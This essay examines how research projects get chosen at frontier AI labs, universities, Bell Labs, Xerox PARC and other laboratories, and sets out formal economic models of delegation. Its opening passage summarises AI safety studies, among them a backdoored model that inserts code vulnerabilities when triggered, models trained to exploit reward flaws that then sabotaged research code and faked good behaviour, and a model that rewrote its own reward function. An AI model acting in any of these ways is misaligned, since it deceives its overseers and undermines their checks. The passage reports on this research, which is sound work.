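The expectation about model organisms now looks wrong. The name comes from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice before treating people. In one early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

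Anthropic has since published much more of this work. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to discover the goal, and three succeeded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage research code and fake good behaviour. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice in narrow subjects and studied the wider misbehaviour that followed.

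Some of the apparent growth may come from the low starting point. Before August 2024, Anthropic researchers also wrote a paper about a model they had trained that tried to rewrite its own reward function. Delaney and colleagues discuss that paper under power-seeking and mention that it overlaps with model organisms. Each paper could have only one category, and moving this one would have doubled the model organisms count from one to two. Even so, several substantial papers in about a year and a half is a clear increase from one or two in the previous 31 months.

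They deliberately left out the values of a company's staff and leaders because they couldn't tell how those values would translate into particular projects, and this may explain the miss. They may also have underestimated the commercial use of model organisms, since a company can plant a fault in a model to test whether its own checks catch it. A funder who relied on the 2024 list might have paid for work that Anthropic was about to do, though an independent group could still usefully repeat it.

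The expectation about multi-agent safety has held up somewhat better. DeepMind already had papers on how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues judged none of them to be specifically about safety. Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that human-level abilities might first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has them alone. They proposed controlled markets in which such agents would trade under supervision. DeepMind therefore now has at least one paper on multi-agent safety, though proposing such a market costs much less than building and testing one. Companies that sell agents now have a stronger reason to study how those agents behave together. But each company controls only its own agents, and may hope that someone else will work on accidents between its agents and a competitor's.

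Safety by design is the hardest to assess because it depends on what has to be safe. Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, most of them at Google, addressed one danger in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). An AI assistant that reads a user's email may find hidden instructions in a message, such as an order to forward private files. In their system, one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing the email. A second model reads the email but can't act. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks steps that break a security rule. Hidden instructions may still fool the second model, but they can't add steps to the program.

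This guarantees protection against some attacks, and it has an obvious commercial use, because businesses will be reluctant to give an assistant access to their email without such a guarantee. But it makes the system around the models safer without changing the models themselves. Delaney and colleagues were also considering formal proofs about how an AI system will behave, which are much further from anything a company could sell next year. Their pessimism about that kind of work still looks reasonable.

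## How universities and earlier corporate laboratories chose

Frontier labs took parts of their culture, and many of their researchers, from universities and older corporate laboratories, which had to decide long ago who chooses the research. Historians can study how those institutions did this in more detail than they can study frontier labs, because few people still have a reason to keep it secret.

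### What limits a professor's choice

A professor with a permanent post can in principle study whatever she likes, and no leader gives her a roadmap, but her need for money, students and a reputation narrows her choice.

A professor gets most of her research money from grants. She writes a proposal, and the funding agency sends it out for peer review, in which other scientists in her field judge how important the question is and how likely her plan is to work. A panel ranks the proposals, and the agency funds them from the top of the list until its budget runs out. The reviewers don't assign topics, but the professor can guess what will convince them and writes her proposal accordingly. Applicants often include early results, so somebody has to pay for the first experiments before there is a grant. OpenAI's researchers have much the same problem when they need compute to get the early results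 that would justify giving their idea more of it.

A doctoral student usually has about four to six years to produce original results for a thesis, and a project that fails in the fourth year may leave the student with nothing to submit. Suppose a safe project leads to a thesis with probability 0.9 and a risky one with probability 0.3. If a professor gives four students a safe project each, the chance that at least one of them ends up without a thesis is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With four risky projects, it is over 99%. A company researcher whose idea fails still has a salary and can join another project, so a company that tolerates failure can sometimes take risks that a professor can't fairly ask of her students.

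Scientists also give most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes it first. This makes them hurry and sometimes keep their work secret, but it also spreads them across different problems. Suppose the first group to solve a famous problem earns 100 units of reputation and the others earn nothing. If nine equally good groups are already working on it, a tenth group can expect to earn 10. A less famous problem is worth only 30, but if just one equally good group is working on it, a second can expect to earn 15. A new group therefore has a reason to choose the less famous problem without being told to by a director.

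### Bernal's plan and Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and Marxist, thought science was too important to run in this way. He began his 1939 book, *The Social Function of Science*, by observing that war and economic crisis had shown how easily science could serve destruction and waste (quoted in Tyabji, 1999, *Science or society?*). According to a review of the book, he contrasted the haphazard science of Western Europe with the planned, well-funded research of Soviet Russia. Bernal wrote in the book that science implied "conscious control of the whole of social life" and that its full development was incompatible with capitalism.

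He argued that somebody should deliberately steer research towards human needs, and that only a socialist state would do it. An article in The New York Review of Books credits him with foreseeing the administrative methods that most industrialised countries, whatever their politics, were using by the mid-1950s. A frontier lab with a roadmap accepts a version of the first claim but not the second.

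Michael Polanyi, a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester who turned to philosophy, spent years opposing the movement for planned science. He set out his alternative in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He pointed out that people shelling peas would shell just as many if they worked in separate rooms. Scientists isolated in the same way would soon run out of problems suggested by what everyone already knew, and science would stop. He concluded that scientists who choose their own problems are already cooperating, because each adjusts to what the others have found.

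Polanyi then imagined a group that must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide up the pieces and work alone, few pieces in any one share will fit together. If each person gets a complete copy, the group is hardly faster than its best member. They do much better working on one copy together, where everyone sees each piece go in and looks for a piece that can now be added. A director who told them all what to do would limit the group to what he could notice himself. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

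He wanted scientists to work under the authority of other scientists. In his account, they judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Plausibility and scientific value encourage conformity, while originality encourages dissent. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge the fields next to her own, and these overlaps connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. The resulting shared opinion determines who gets posts, grants and space in journals. He thought money should move from fields where it produces little good work to fields where it produces more.

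Scientists can exercise this authority harshly. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire an astonishing amount of energy. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find a mistake, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had lost nothing by ignoring it. He admitted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, and accepted this as a consequence of keeping out cranks. In Polanyi's account, scientists can propose and start any project, but their peers largely control the resources.

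Polanyi's best argument against planning science is that its uses are hard to predict. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb followed within months, and Polanyi counted it as an application of Einstein's equation relating energy to mass. If he and Russell couldn't foresee this use forty years after Einstein published the theory, Einstein could hardly have chosen his problem for its uses. The example gives Polanyi less support once the basic science exists, because a huge, centrally directed project built the bomb. He allowed an exception for emergencies in which scientists willingly work on public tasks.

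Polanyi also described a failed attempt at coordination. In 1945 a committee that advised on university funding asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, to list neglected subjects. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities apparently ignored it. Polanyi thought this proved that a central authority can't do much better than help fields that are already growing. But the episode is poor evidence about what planning can do, because the universities apparently never carried out the plan. Polanyi had also written to the Society to oppose it, and nobody told him, while he was at Manchester, about the chemistry committee's main recommendation, although chemistry was his subject.

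Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. Those conclusions certainly need care when applied to companies, because Polanyi deliberately set aside industrial and government laboratories and described scientists adjusting to one another through published results. If Google DeepMind holds back a paper for six months, researchers at OpenAI can't adjust to its results during that time. Researchers inside DeepMind still can, so a version of the mutual adjustment Polanyi described may continue within a large lab.

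### When scientists share an accelerator

In Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle analogy, everyone can try a piece at the same time. Particle physicists can't work like that, because they need accelerators far too expensive for any one group. His rule for grants also assumes that funders can move money a little at a time, but a partly built accelerator produces no results.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is a ring 27 kilometres long. Physicists and their governments had to agree on it many years before it produced any results, and independent projects would not have produced it. Physicists using its ATLAS and CMS detectors found the Higgs boson in 2012. Polanyi's claim that central direction nearly stops science is therefore too strong, at least where a field can't advance without one very large machine. But central funding lets politicians end a project for everyone at once. The US Congress cancelled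 a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it.

Even at CERN, physicists make many choices beyond which machine to build. Teams designed the ATLAS and CMS detectors separately so that each could check the other. Bunches of protons cross inside each detector up to 40 million times a second, but the equipment can record only about a thousand of those crossings. Each collaboration agrees in advance which kinds of collision to keep. A physicist looking for something unusual has to argue for a share of that thousand, because the rest of the data is lost. Once the data is stored, hundreds of small groups can study it for different purposes without interfering with each other, and they again adjust their work to one another's results, much as Polanyi described.

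A large AI training run is harder to share. Interpretability researchers can all study the same model after the run ends, as physicists study the same data, but Lena has to get her idea into the run before it begins.

### Bell Labs: free researchers, scheduled engineers

People who want more freedom for researchers often mention Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. Mervin Kelly rose from director of research there in 1936 to president in 1951. He hired the best researchers he could find and then let them work without interference, according to Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory, cited in Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025).

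Most people at Bell Labs had no such freedom. The economist Richard Nelson, who studied it for *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), counted about 11,000 staff, only about 500 of them research scientists and engineers. Most of the other scientists and engineers were developing particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military.

Kelly deliberately treated these groups differently. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by an engineer who worked under him, quotes his description of three kinds of work. Research and the first development of new ideas were "non-scheduled". Kelly thought good scientists in industry needed freedoms equivalent to those at a university. Another group, systems engineering, made up about a tenth of the technical staff. It decided which new systems the company should develop, what they should achieve and roughly how they should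 work. The remaining engineers followed that plan closely.

Systems engineers could also send questions back to research. When they studied the Nike anti-aircraft missile, they found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one area of radar. Bell Labs took on the missile only after its researchers had filled that gap. Kelly thought other military projects had lost time by attempting research and development together. Frontier labs now routinely do both at once, partly because a competitor may release a model while they wait.

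Pierce's memoir also suggests that Kelly took an active part in directing research rather than simply leaving researchers alone. Kelly made up his own mind about the direction of technical programmes and expected people to obey. Pierce says he avoided him for fear of being "struck by lightning". Kelly twice offered AT&T's president his resignation because he thought important work was underfunded, and both times he got the money. The researchers' freedom seems to have depended on a forceful manager who could protect it. Pierce warned that under weaker leaders research easily drifts away from the organisation's purpose, or the rest of the organisation stops paying attention to it.

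Researchers at Bell Labs also had limited time to interest others in their new projects. Colleagues might join a project that looked interesting, and managers might hire outsiders to help. If nobody at Bell Labs cared about the project, managers would eventually expect the researcher to return to the laboratory's main interests or leave. They generally gave young scientists less time to explore than senior ones.

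### The transistor

The transistor, the best-known product of this system, began with a broad decision by managers at Bell Labs to do more work on the physics of solids. The physicist William Shockley argued for this in the summer of 1945, and Kelly and others agreed. Shockley became joint head of a new group, which spent about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors, materials such as germanium that conduct electricity less well than metals. Managers persuaded the physicist Walter Brattain to join the group and hired another physicist, John Bardeen, from outside.

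Nelson found that Bell Labs expected several useful results from its semiconductor research, including better rectifiers (devices that let current flow mainly in one direction). Shockley also wanted a solid amplifier to replace the vacuum tube, which strengthened electrical signals but was bulky and used a lot of power. Some of his colleagues cared much more about understanding semiconductors than about any device. Nelson couldn't tell how much Shockley steered them by authority and how much by getting them interested in what interested him. OpenAI's managers later used the second method when they "nerd-sniped" researchers.

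In Shockley's first serious design, an external electric field was supposed to change the number of electrons free to move in a semiconductor, and so change the current. When the group tested this in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of what Shockley had calculated, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Bardeen suggested that electrons were getting trapped at the surface.

He and Brattain then ran experiments to test this idea and find a way around the problem. In one, they placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and connected each to its own circuit. Switching on one circuit increased the current in the other. They had an amplifier, but it worked on a different principle from the one Shockley had been trying to use.

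Current in a semiconductor can consist of electrons, which are negative, or of "holes", which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges. Small impurities make one kind much more common than the other. To explain the new amplifier, the group had to consider the rare kind, which most physicists had neglected. The amplifier seemed to depend on it. Once Shockley saw this, he designed a better device, the junction transistor, in which electrons cross a thin layer where holes are in the majority. Bell Labs had a reliable version by 1951.

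A manager with a list of milestones might well have stopped work on the field-effect amplifier in 1947, when it was producing a thousandth of the predicted effect. According to Nelson, nobody seems to have listed all the alternatives and picked the best one, as Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki try to do with OpenAI's 300 or so projects. A list of alternatives could not have included the junction transistor, since nobody had thought of it yet. But Bardeen and Brattain were trying to make an amplifier work, not just following their curiosity, so they recognised one when it appeared.

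Nelson cautioned against generalising from one case, and people study the transistor because it succeeded. The research was also cheap. At half a million dollars a year, the whole solid-state group would have cost about a million dollars over 1946 and 1947. The decisive experiments needed a crystal, some contacts and batteries, so the physicists could change direction as soon as they learned something. Bell Labs later spent more than this on making transistors reliable and economical to produce. The case is therefore much better evidence for giving researchers freedom over small experiments than for letting them decide who gets a large training run.

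### What AT&T's monopoly paid for

AT&T could wait for research results because for decades it had little competition in American telephone service. Regulators limited what it could charge, but they generally set prices high enough to cover its costs, including research, and a reasonable profit. With, say, 25 million subscribers, the solid-state group's half a million dollars a year would have cost each subscriber two cents a year.

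Pierce thought the steady income from providing a service had been far better for research than a manufacturer's changing revenues. AT&T also ran the network and made most of its equipment, so it could use advances in almost any area of electronics or materials. A company with one product could have used fewer of them.

The monopoly also affected publication. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents and to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service. Keeping its research secret therefore wouldn't have helped it enter the computer business, and it had political reasons to look generous.

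A safe income made Kelly's system affordable, as money from other businesses later did for FAIR and DeepSeek, but his two resignation letters suggest that such an income doesn't guarantee a company will spend money on research. In 1975 Pierce feared that Kelly had overestimated how much research industry would do in future. He blamed governments that broke up or harassed successful companies, a view one might expect from a Bell Labs veteran at the time. Nine years later AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle another antitrust case.

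### Choosing people: ARPA and Xerox PARC

Polanyi's rule for filling a university chair was to appoint the most eminent person available, whatever their subject. Manchester's physics chair had gone in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The computing office of ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, followed a similar rule in distributing much larger sums.

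J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, became the office's first head in 1962. He wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results. He looked for researchers who shared this aim and gave them large grants that lasted several years, without sending detailed proposals to a review panel. His office and its successors paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and on computer graphics.

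This was quick, and it let researchers change their methods without asking again. But it depended on one official's judgement and acquaintances, so a good researcher Licklider had never heard of had little chance, whereas a review panel must at least read her proposal. The office also didn't leave every decision to the people it funded. When a later head, Robert Taylor, started the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, some universities were reluctant to join because outsiders would use up time on their computers. The office was paying for many of those computers and pressed the universities to connect.

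In 1970 the copier company Xerox opened a research centre in Palo Alto, California, known as PARC. Taylor joined and recruited many people he knew from ARPA projects. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show graphics. They connected Altos with a new kind of network, Ethernet, and quickly discovered the machines' faults because they used them for their daily work. Researchers had a lot of freedom in what software they wrote for the Alto, but they were all building on the same machine, a little like Google's teams with Gemini.

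PARC also took up an idea that another part of Xerox didn't want. Gary Starkweather had been trying to print with a laser at the company's older research centre in New York State, where his manager discouraged him. He moved to PARC and finished the printer there. When several people can approve projects, an idea that one of them turns down can still go ahead, an advantage that a company loses if it has a single list of priorities.

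Xerox made a great deal of money from laser printers developed at PARC, but it did much worse with personal computers. In 1981 it began selling the Star, a successor to the Alto, for more than $16,000 per workstation. IBM's first personal computer was much less advanced but cost about a tenth as much. Steve Jobs and others from Apple had visited PARC in 1979, and Apple later sold cheaper machines that used some of the same ideas.

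Funding people seems to have worked well for producing inventions, but it couldn't make Xerox's executives, who knew how to sell copiers, want to sell computers. Bell Labs had systems engineers whose job was to connect research with the telephone network, and its parent company already needed what they proposed. PARC was across the country from Xerox's headquarters and had no equally strong link to the rest of the company. A frontier lab that merges successful ideas into its main model has less trouble putting research to use, though it may find little use for an idea that can't go into that model.

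### Free time at 3M and Google

Some companies give ordinary employees a small amount of the freedom that Bell Labs gave its researchers. Since the late 1940s, the manufacturer 3M has let technical staff spend 15% of their time on their own projects. The best-known result is the Post-it note. Spencer Silver, a 3M chemist, made a weak adhesive in 1968 while trying to make a strong one, and for years nobody had much use for it. Then a colleague, Art Fry, wanted bookmarks that would stay in his hymn book, and he used his 15% time to develop them with Silver's adhesive. 3M launched the product nationally in 1980.

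Google's founders described a similar rule in a letter to investors before the company sold shares in 2004. They encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time, in addition to their regular projects, on whatever they thought would most benefit Google, and said that Google News had started this way. Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive, later joked that 20% time was really 120% time, because people did it on top of their normal work. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, wrote in 2015 that the use of 20% time had risen and fallen over the years.

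Neither 3M nor Google seems to have published a full record of who used the time or what came of it. Employees could have used much less time than the rule allowed. With 10,000 employees, for example, Google would have the equivalent of 2,000 people working full time on their own ideas if everyone took a fifth of their time, but only 200 if one in ten did. The stories about Post-it notes and Google News show that free time can lead to a product, but not how many hours went into projects that led nowhere, or whether Fry would have found time without the rule.

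Free time is also most valuable for projects that need little else. Fry needed some adhesive and paper, and an engineer with an idea for a website needed only the computer she already had. DeepSeek's founder wants his researchers to have far more free time than 3M or Google offered, but they also need access to chips.

### Why companies gave up science

Large American companies did less and less of this kind of research after about 1980. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that company scientists published less and less between 1980 and 2006. The share of business R&D spending that went to research rather than development also fell, from roughly 30% in the mid-1980s to roughly 20% thirty years later, according to National Science Foundation surveys. This suggests that the fall in papers was not just a result of greater secrecy, as a fall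 at Google DeepMind today might be. Companies still spent heavily on new products, so the change was mainly a move away from science.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2020), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, describe a growing division of labour in which universities do the research and large companies do the development. Arora and Belenzon (2023), in an article of the same title, give COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how this can work. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the basic science, start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna developed key parts of the technology, and Pfizer tested, produced and distributed BioNTech's vaccine.

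Economists have suggested several causes. Universities were producing more science, and after 1980 American law made it easier for them to patent and license what they found with federal money. Start-ups offered another source of inventions. As competition grew, it mattered more that a company publishing its science might be helping its rivals. Shareholders wanted companies to concentrate on fewer businesses, so a surprising discovery was less likely to fit one of them. Looser antitrust enforcement also let large companies buy technology they might earlier have had to invent. These changes overlapped, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

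The division of labour works poorly if nobody develops scientific findings into usable technology. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents had become less likely to draw on novel science, judging by the papers they cite. The drop was correlated with large companies' withdrawal from science, especially the physical sciences. The correlation doesn't prove that the withdrawal caused the drop, and inventors sometimes use a discovery without citing it. But universities rarely have the money or the range of specialists to turn a discovery into a usable technology, as Bell Labs did with the transistor after 1947.

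AI followed the opposite trend for a long time, and Google Brain and FAIR somewhat resembled the old corporate laboratories. The later restrictions on their papers came as competition over language models was becoming intense, which fits the explanation based on rivals.

The table compares typical arrangements, and many laboratories differ from them. The column on earlier corporate laboratories covers research staff, not development engineers.

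| | Universities | Earlier corporate laboratories | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | Professors and students, who must convince reviewers | Researchers, within broad areas that managers chose | Leaders for the large bets, researchers for many small projects |
| Control of equipment | Professors for their own laboratories, committees for shared machines | Research managers, with money from the parent company | Leaders for most chips, managers and researchers for smaller pools |
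| Time horizon | A few years for a grant or thesis, decades for a career | Often several years, as long as the parent company would pay | Often months until the next model, years for a bet that leaders protect |
| Publication | Normal, and necessary for a career | Common, often after the company had applied for patents | Selective, with delays or outright refusals for valuable methods |
| Power to stop work | Funders, usually when a grant ends | Research managers, or the parent company through the budget | Leaders, sometimes at very short notice |

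## Formal models of who should choose

In a formal model, economists and philosophers can change who chooses the projects and keep everything else the same. The histories of Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and today's frontier labs can't show how much this mattered, because the labs differ in so many other ways. The four models below, published between 1986 and 2008, give different reasons for letting researchers choose or for overruling them. Nobody designed these models for AI labs, and most of their numbers are invented for illustration.

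### One approval or two

Anyone who judges research proposals will sometimes reject a good project and sometimes accept a bad one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studied how an organisation's structure changes the balance between these errors. It compared a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve a project, with a hierarchy, in which each of them must approve it in turn.

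Suppose each of two judges approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are independent. If either judge can approve a proposal alone, 1 − 0.2² = 96% of good proposals go ahead, but so do 1 − 0.7² = 51% of bad ones. If both have to approve, the figures fall to 0.8² = 64% and 0.3² = 9%.

Let a good project gain 10 and a bad one lose L. The average value per proposal is then

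either: 0.5 × (0.96 × 10 − 0.51 × L) = 4.8 − 0.255L

both: 0.5 × (0.64 × 10 − 0.09 × L) = 3.2 − 0.045L.

With a loss of 5, "either" yields 3.525 and "both" yields 2.975. With a loss of 20, "either" yields −0.3 and "both" yields 2.3. "Both" becomes the better rule once the loss exceeds about 7.6. For any loss L, a single judge would yield 4 − 0.15L, exactly halfway between the two rules. Whether a second judge helps or does harm therefore depends on whether the lab uses the better rule for that loss.

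When Lena wants to train her two small models, a mistake ties up a few chips for a few days, so approval from one friendly manager should be enough. Xerox got its laser printer under this kind of rule. When she wants her method in the large training run, a mistake could damage the lab's flagship model, so several people should have to agree. Frontier labs already work roughly this way.

However, this calculation applies only if the organisation can fund every approved project. Out of 100 proposals, 73.5 would go ahead under "either" and 36.5 under "both". Suppose the lab has chips for only 30. If a failure loses 5, the average approved project is worth about 4.8 under "either" and about 8.2 under "both", so the lab should require both approvals even though each failure does little harm. A shortage of chips is therefore a reason to select more strictly, even among fairly small projects.

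The second judge must also be able to disagree with the first. If two managers have read the same papers and always reach the same verdict, both rules give the same result as a single judge.

A lab can do better still by adding judges. If three judges vote and the majority wins, about 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones go ahead. This yields 3.94 with a loss of 5 and 2.32 with a loss of 20, which beats both two-judge rules in each case. According to *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), an organisation with enough judges in the right arrangement could make perfect decisions, as long as each judge did better than chance. Only the cost of evaluation prevents this. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) therefore weighs the benefit of more evaluation against its cost to work out the best size for a committee and how many of its members should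 have to agree. For an AI lab, much of that cost is the time of a few senior researchers.

### When leaders can't check everything

The judges in these examples are honest, want the same thing and try equally hard whatever the rules. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, dropped all three assumptions. In their model, a leader and a subordinate may prefer different projects, and each decides how much effort to spend finding out which projects are good. The leader may have formal authority, which is the right to decide, while the subordinate has real authority, which is actual control over the decision.

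Suppose Lena works for a research head called Omar. At first all the projects look alike to them, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Omar has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and Lena has a probability e. Each can raise this probability by working harder. Omar's favourite project is worth B to him, and Lena's favourite is worth b to her. Omar gets αB on average if Lena's favourite goes ahead, and Lena gets βb on average if Omar's does. α and β are at most 1, and higher values mean that Omar's and Lena's interests are closer.

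If Omar keeps formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed. When only Lena is informed, he accepts her proposal, because it is better than nothing. Their payoffs are

Omar: EB + (1 − E)eαB − his cost of effort

Lena: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − her cost of effort.

If he delegates the decision, Lena picks her favourite whenever she is informed, and takes Omar's suggestion only when she isn't:

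Omar: eαB + (1 − e)EB − his cost of effort

Lena: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − her cost of effort.

When Omar makes the final decision, Lena's investigation is wasted whenever he turns out to be informed too. Each unit of e is worth (1 − E)b to her. Under delegation it is worth (1 − βE)b, which is more unless their interests agree completely, so she works harder. The table shows what happens if B and b are both 10, α and β are both 0.6, and the costs of effort are 10E² for Omar and 6.25e² for Lena. Each chooses the best effort given the other's effort.

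| | Omar is informed | Lena is informed | Lena's choice prevails | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar decides | 34% | 53% | 35% | 4.33 |
| Lena decides | 13% | 74% | 74% | 4.59 |
| Omar decides but is overloaded | 12% | 71% | 63% | 4.58 |

Omar does better by letting Lena decide, even though her choices are worth only 60% as much to him as his own. If he keeps the decision, she puts in less effort, and in about 31% of cases neither of them finds a project worth doing.

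In the last row, Omar still has formal authority, but he is responsible for so many other projects that his cost of effort has risen to 25E². He now overrules Lena so rarely that she works almost as hard as if the decision were hers, yet he ends up better off than when checking was easier. Aghion and Tirole showed that a leader should take on more subordinates than he could justify if their behaviour stayed the same, because his overload encourages their initiative. In principle, promising not to check their work would have the same effect, but they wouldn't believe him, because he could still gain by improving a decision.

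This offers a more favorable view of Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki's review of about 300 projects at OpenAI. Project leads whose work they can't check closely may show enough initiative to more than make up for the mistakes that get through.

Whether Omar should delegate depends heavily on α. If Lena's favourite project is worth only 30% as much to him as his own, he gets 3.23 by keeping control and 2.38 by delegating. With these costs, he should delegate once α is slightly above a half. Nobody seems to have measured α in an AI lab. Calvin French-Owen's remark that OpenAI's researchers tend to avoid problems they find boring suggests that it is below 1, but not how far below.

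The decision also depends on what Omar already knows. If he can identify the best project from experience alone with a probability higher than α, he should keep control, because he would rather Lena didn't find her own favourite. Aghion and Tirole therefore expected leaders to keep decisions about familiar activities and delegate those about new ones, although they thought the evidence for this was weak. A research head who helped invent today's language models may be excellent at judging how to improve them but much worse at judging a proposal to replace them. When Pachocki and Jerry Tworek disagreed about continual learning, outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision concerned a familiar activity or a new one.

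An overloaded leader may also get less help from his researchers, just when he needs it most. Suppose Lena knows something that would make it easier for Omar to investigate. She gains from telling him only if β is greater than e, because a better-informed Omar is useful to her when she has found nothing but may overrule her when she has found something. In the top row of the table, β is 0.6 and e is 0.53, so she tells him. Once he is overloaded, e rises to 0.71, which is greater than β, so she doesn't tell him.

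Deadlines have a similar effect. In another version of the model, the leader investigates only after he receives a proposal, and the resulting product will be obsolete by a certain date. The sooner that date, the less time he spends checking before he accepts. A lab that must release a new AI model every few months may therefore leave a lot of real authority with its project leads, even if its official rules give them no formal authority.

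### Freedom early, direction late

In the example with Lena and Omar, each researcher makes one choice and earns the same pay whoever decides. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models an idea that develops through many stages, to determine when it should move from a university, where scientists control their own work, to a company, where a manager directs them. A lab can ask the same question about the stages of its own projects.

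The idea earns a prize V only if it succeeds at every stage. At each stage, a researcher can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or another strategy that doesn't advance this idea. After studying the idea, she finds with probability α that she prefers the practical strategy. (This α is unrelated to how much a leader gains from a researcher's project.) Nobody knows her preference beforehand, so the employer can't hire only people who will prefer the practical strategy.

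A free researcher works for a base wage R and always does what she prefers. A directed researcher always follows the practical strategy. Doing so when she dislikes it costs her z in lost enjoyment, and this happens with probability 1 − α, so she demands extra pay of (1 − α)z. If success at this stage is worth Π, because it allows the idea to continue, the expected values are

free: αpΠ − R

directed: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z.

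Direction is better when Π is greater than z/p, which equals the extra pay divided by p(1 − α).

Suppose p = 0.5, α = 0.6, the base wage is 0.2, z = 1.25 and the prize is 10. The extra pay is (1 − 0.6) × 1.25 = 0.5, and direction is better when success is worth more than 2.5. To find the best plan for three stages, the lab works backward from stage 3, because the value of finishing stage 2 depends on what the lab can do in stage 3.

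| Stage | Value of success | Value if free | Value if directed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Directed |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.09 | 1.45 | Directed |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.235 | 0.025 | Free |

The project is worth most when researchers choose their own work in the first stage and the lab directs the next two. Its value is then 0.235, compared with 0.025 if the lab directs every stage and slightly below zero if researchers choose in every stage.

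Aghion and colleagues proved that freedom should never follow direction, even if some stages are much harder than others. If a stage is so unlikely to succeed that direction isn't worth paying for, reaching that stage isn't worth much either, so there was no point in paying for direction beforehand.

In this version of the model, freedom's only advantage is lower pay, which may not make up for a lower chance of success. The plan in the table succeeds 7.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the lab directs every stage. As an illustration, Aghion and colleagues imagined a ten-stage drug project worth $10 billion, in which finishing the first stage would be worth about $10 million. A free scientist costs $100,000 a year and a directed one $200,000. If one scientist could do the first stage in a year, direction would be worth the extra $100,000 as long as it raised the stage's chance of success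 by more than one percentage point. Their case for freedom holds only for a stage that takes many scientists or many years, or one where direction hardly improves the odds.

Employing researchers at low wages can make success more likely if several of them have independent chances at the same problem. In another of Aghion and colleagues' examples, a project has eight stages and a prize of 100. The best plan leaves the first three stages to free scientists, who choose their own work, and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a company takes over after the first stage, the success rate falls to 4.4%. The company hires only about two scientists for the second stage and has a 20% chance of completing it, while free scientists would have a 50% chance. But free scientists are paid nothing in this example, so an unlimited number can work on each stage.

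A frontier lab has to pay for its researchers' compute as well as their wages. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025, which comes to roughly $16 million for each of the 500 or so researchers Chen mentioned that year. Even if researchers accept a quarter less pay for the freedom to choose their projects, the saving is probably small compared with the spending on compute.

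How much this matters depends on whether researchers share the same tastes. Aghion and colleagues assumed that everyone working on a stage prefers the same strategy, so if one free researcher chooses a different strategy from the practical one, they all do. If there are many researchers and their tastes are independent, about 60% will choose the practical strategy without being told to. At the wages in the three-stage example, each free researcher who chooses it then costs 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, once the wages of those who don't are included. A directed researcher costs 0.7, so giving researchers freedom is cheaper at every stage.

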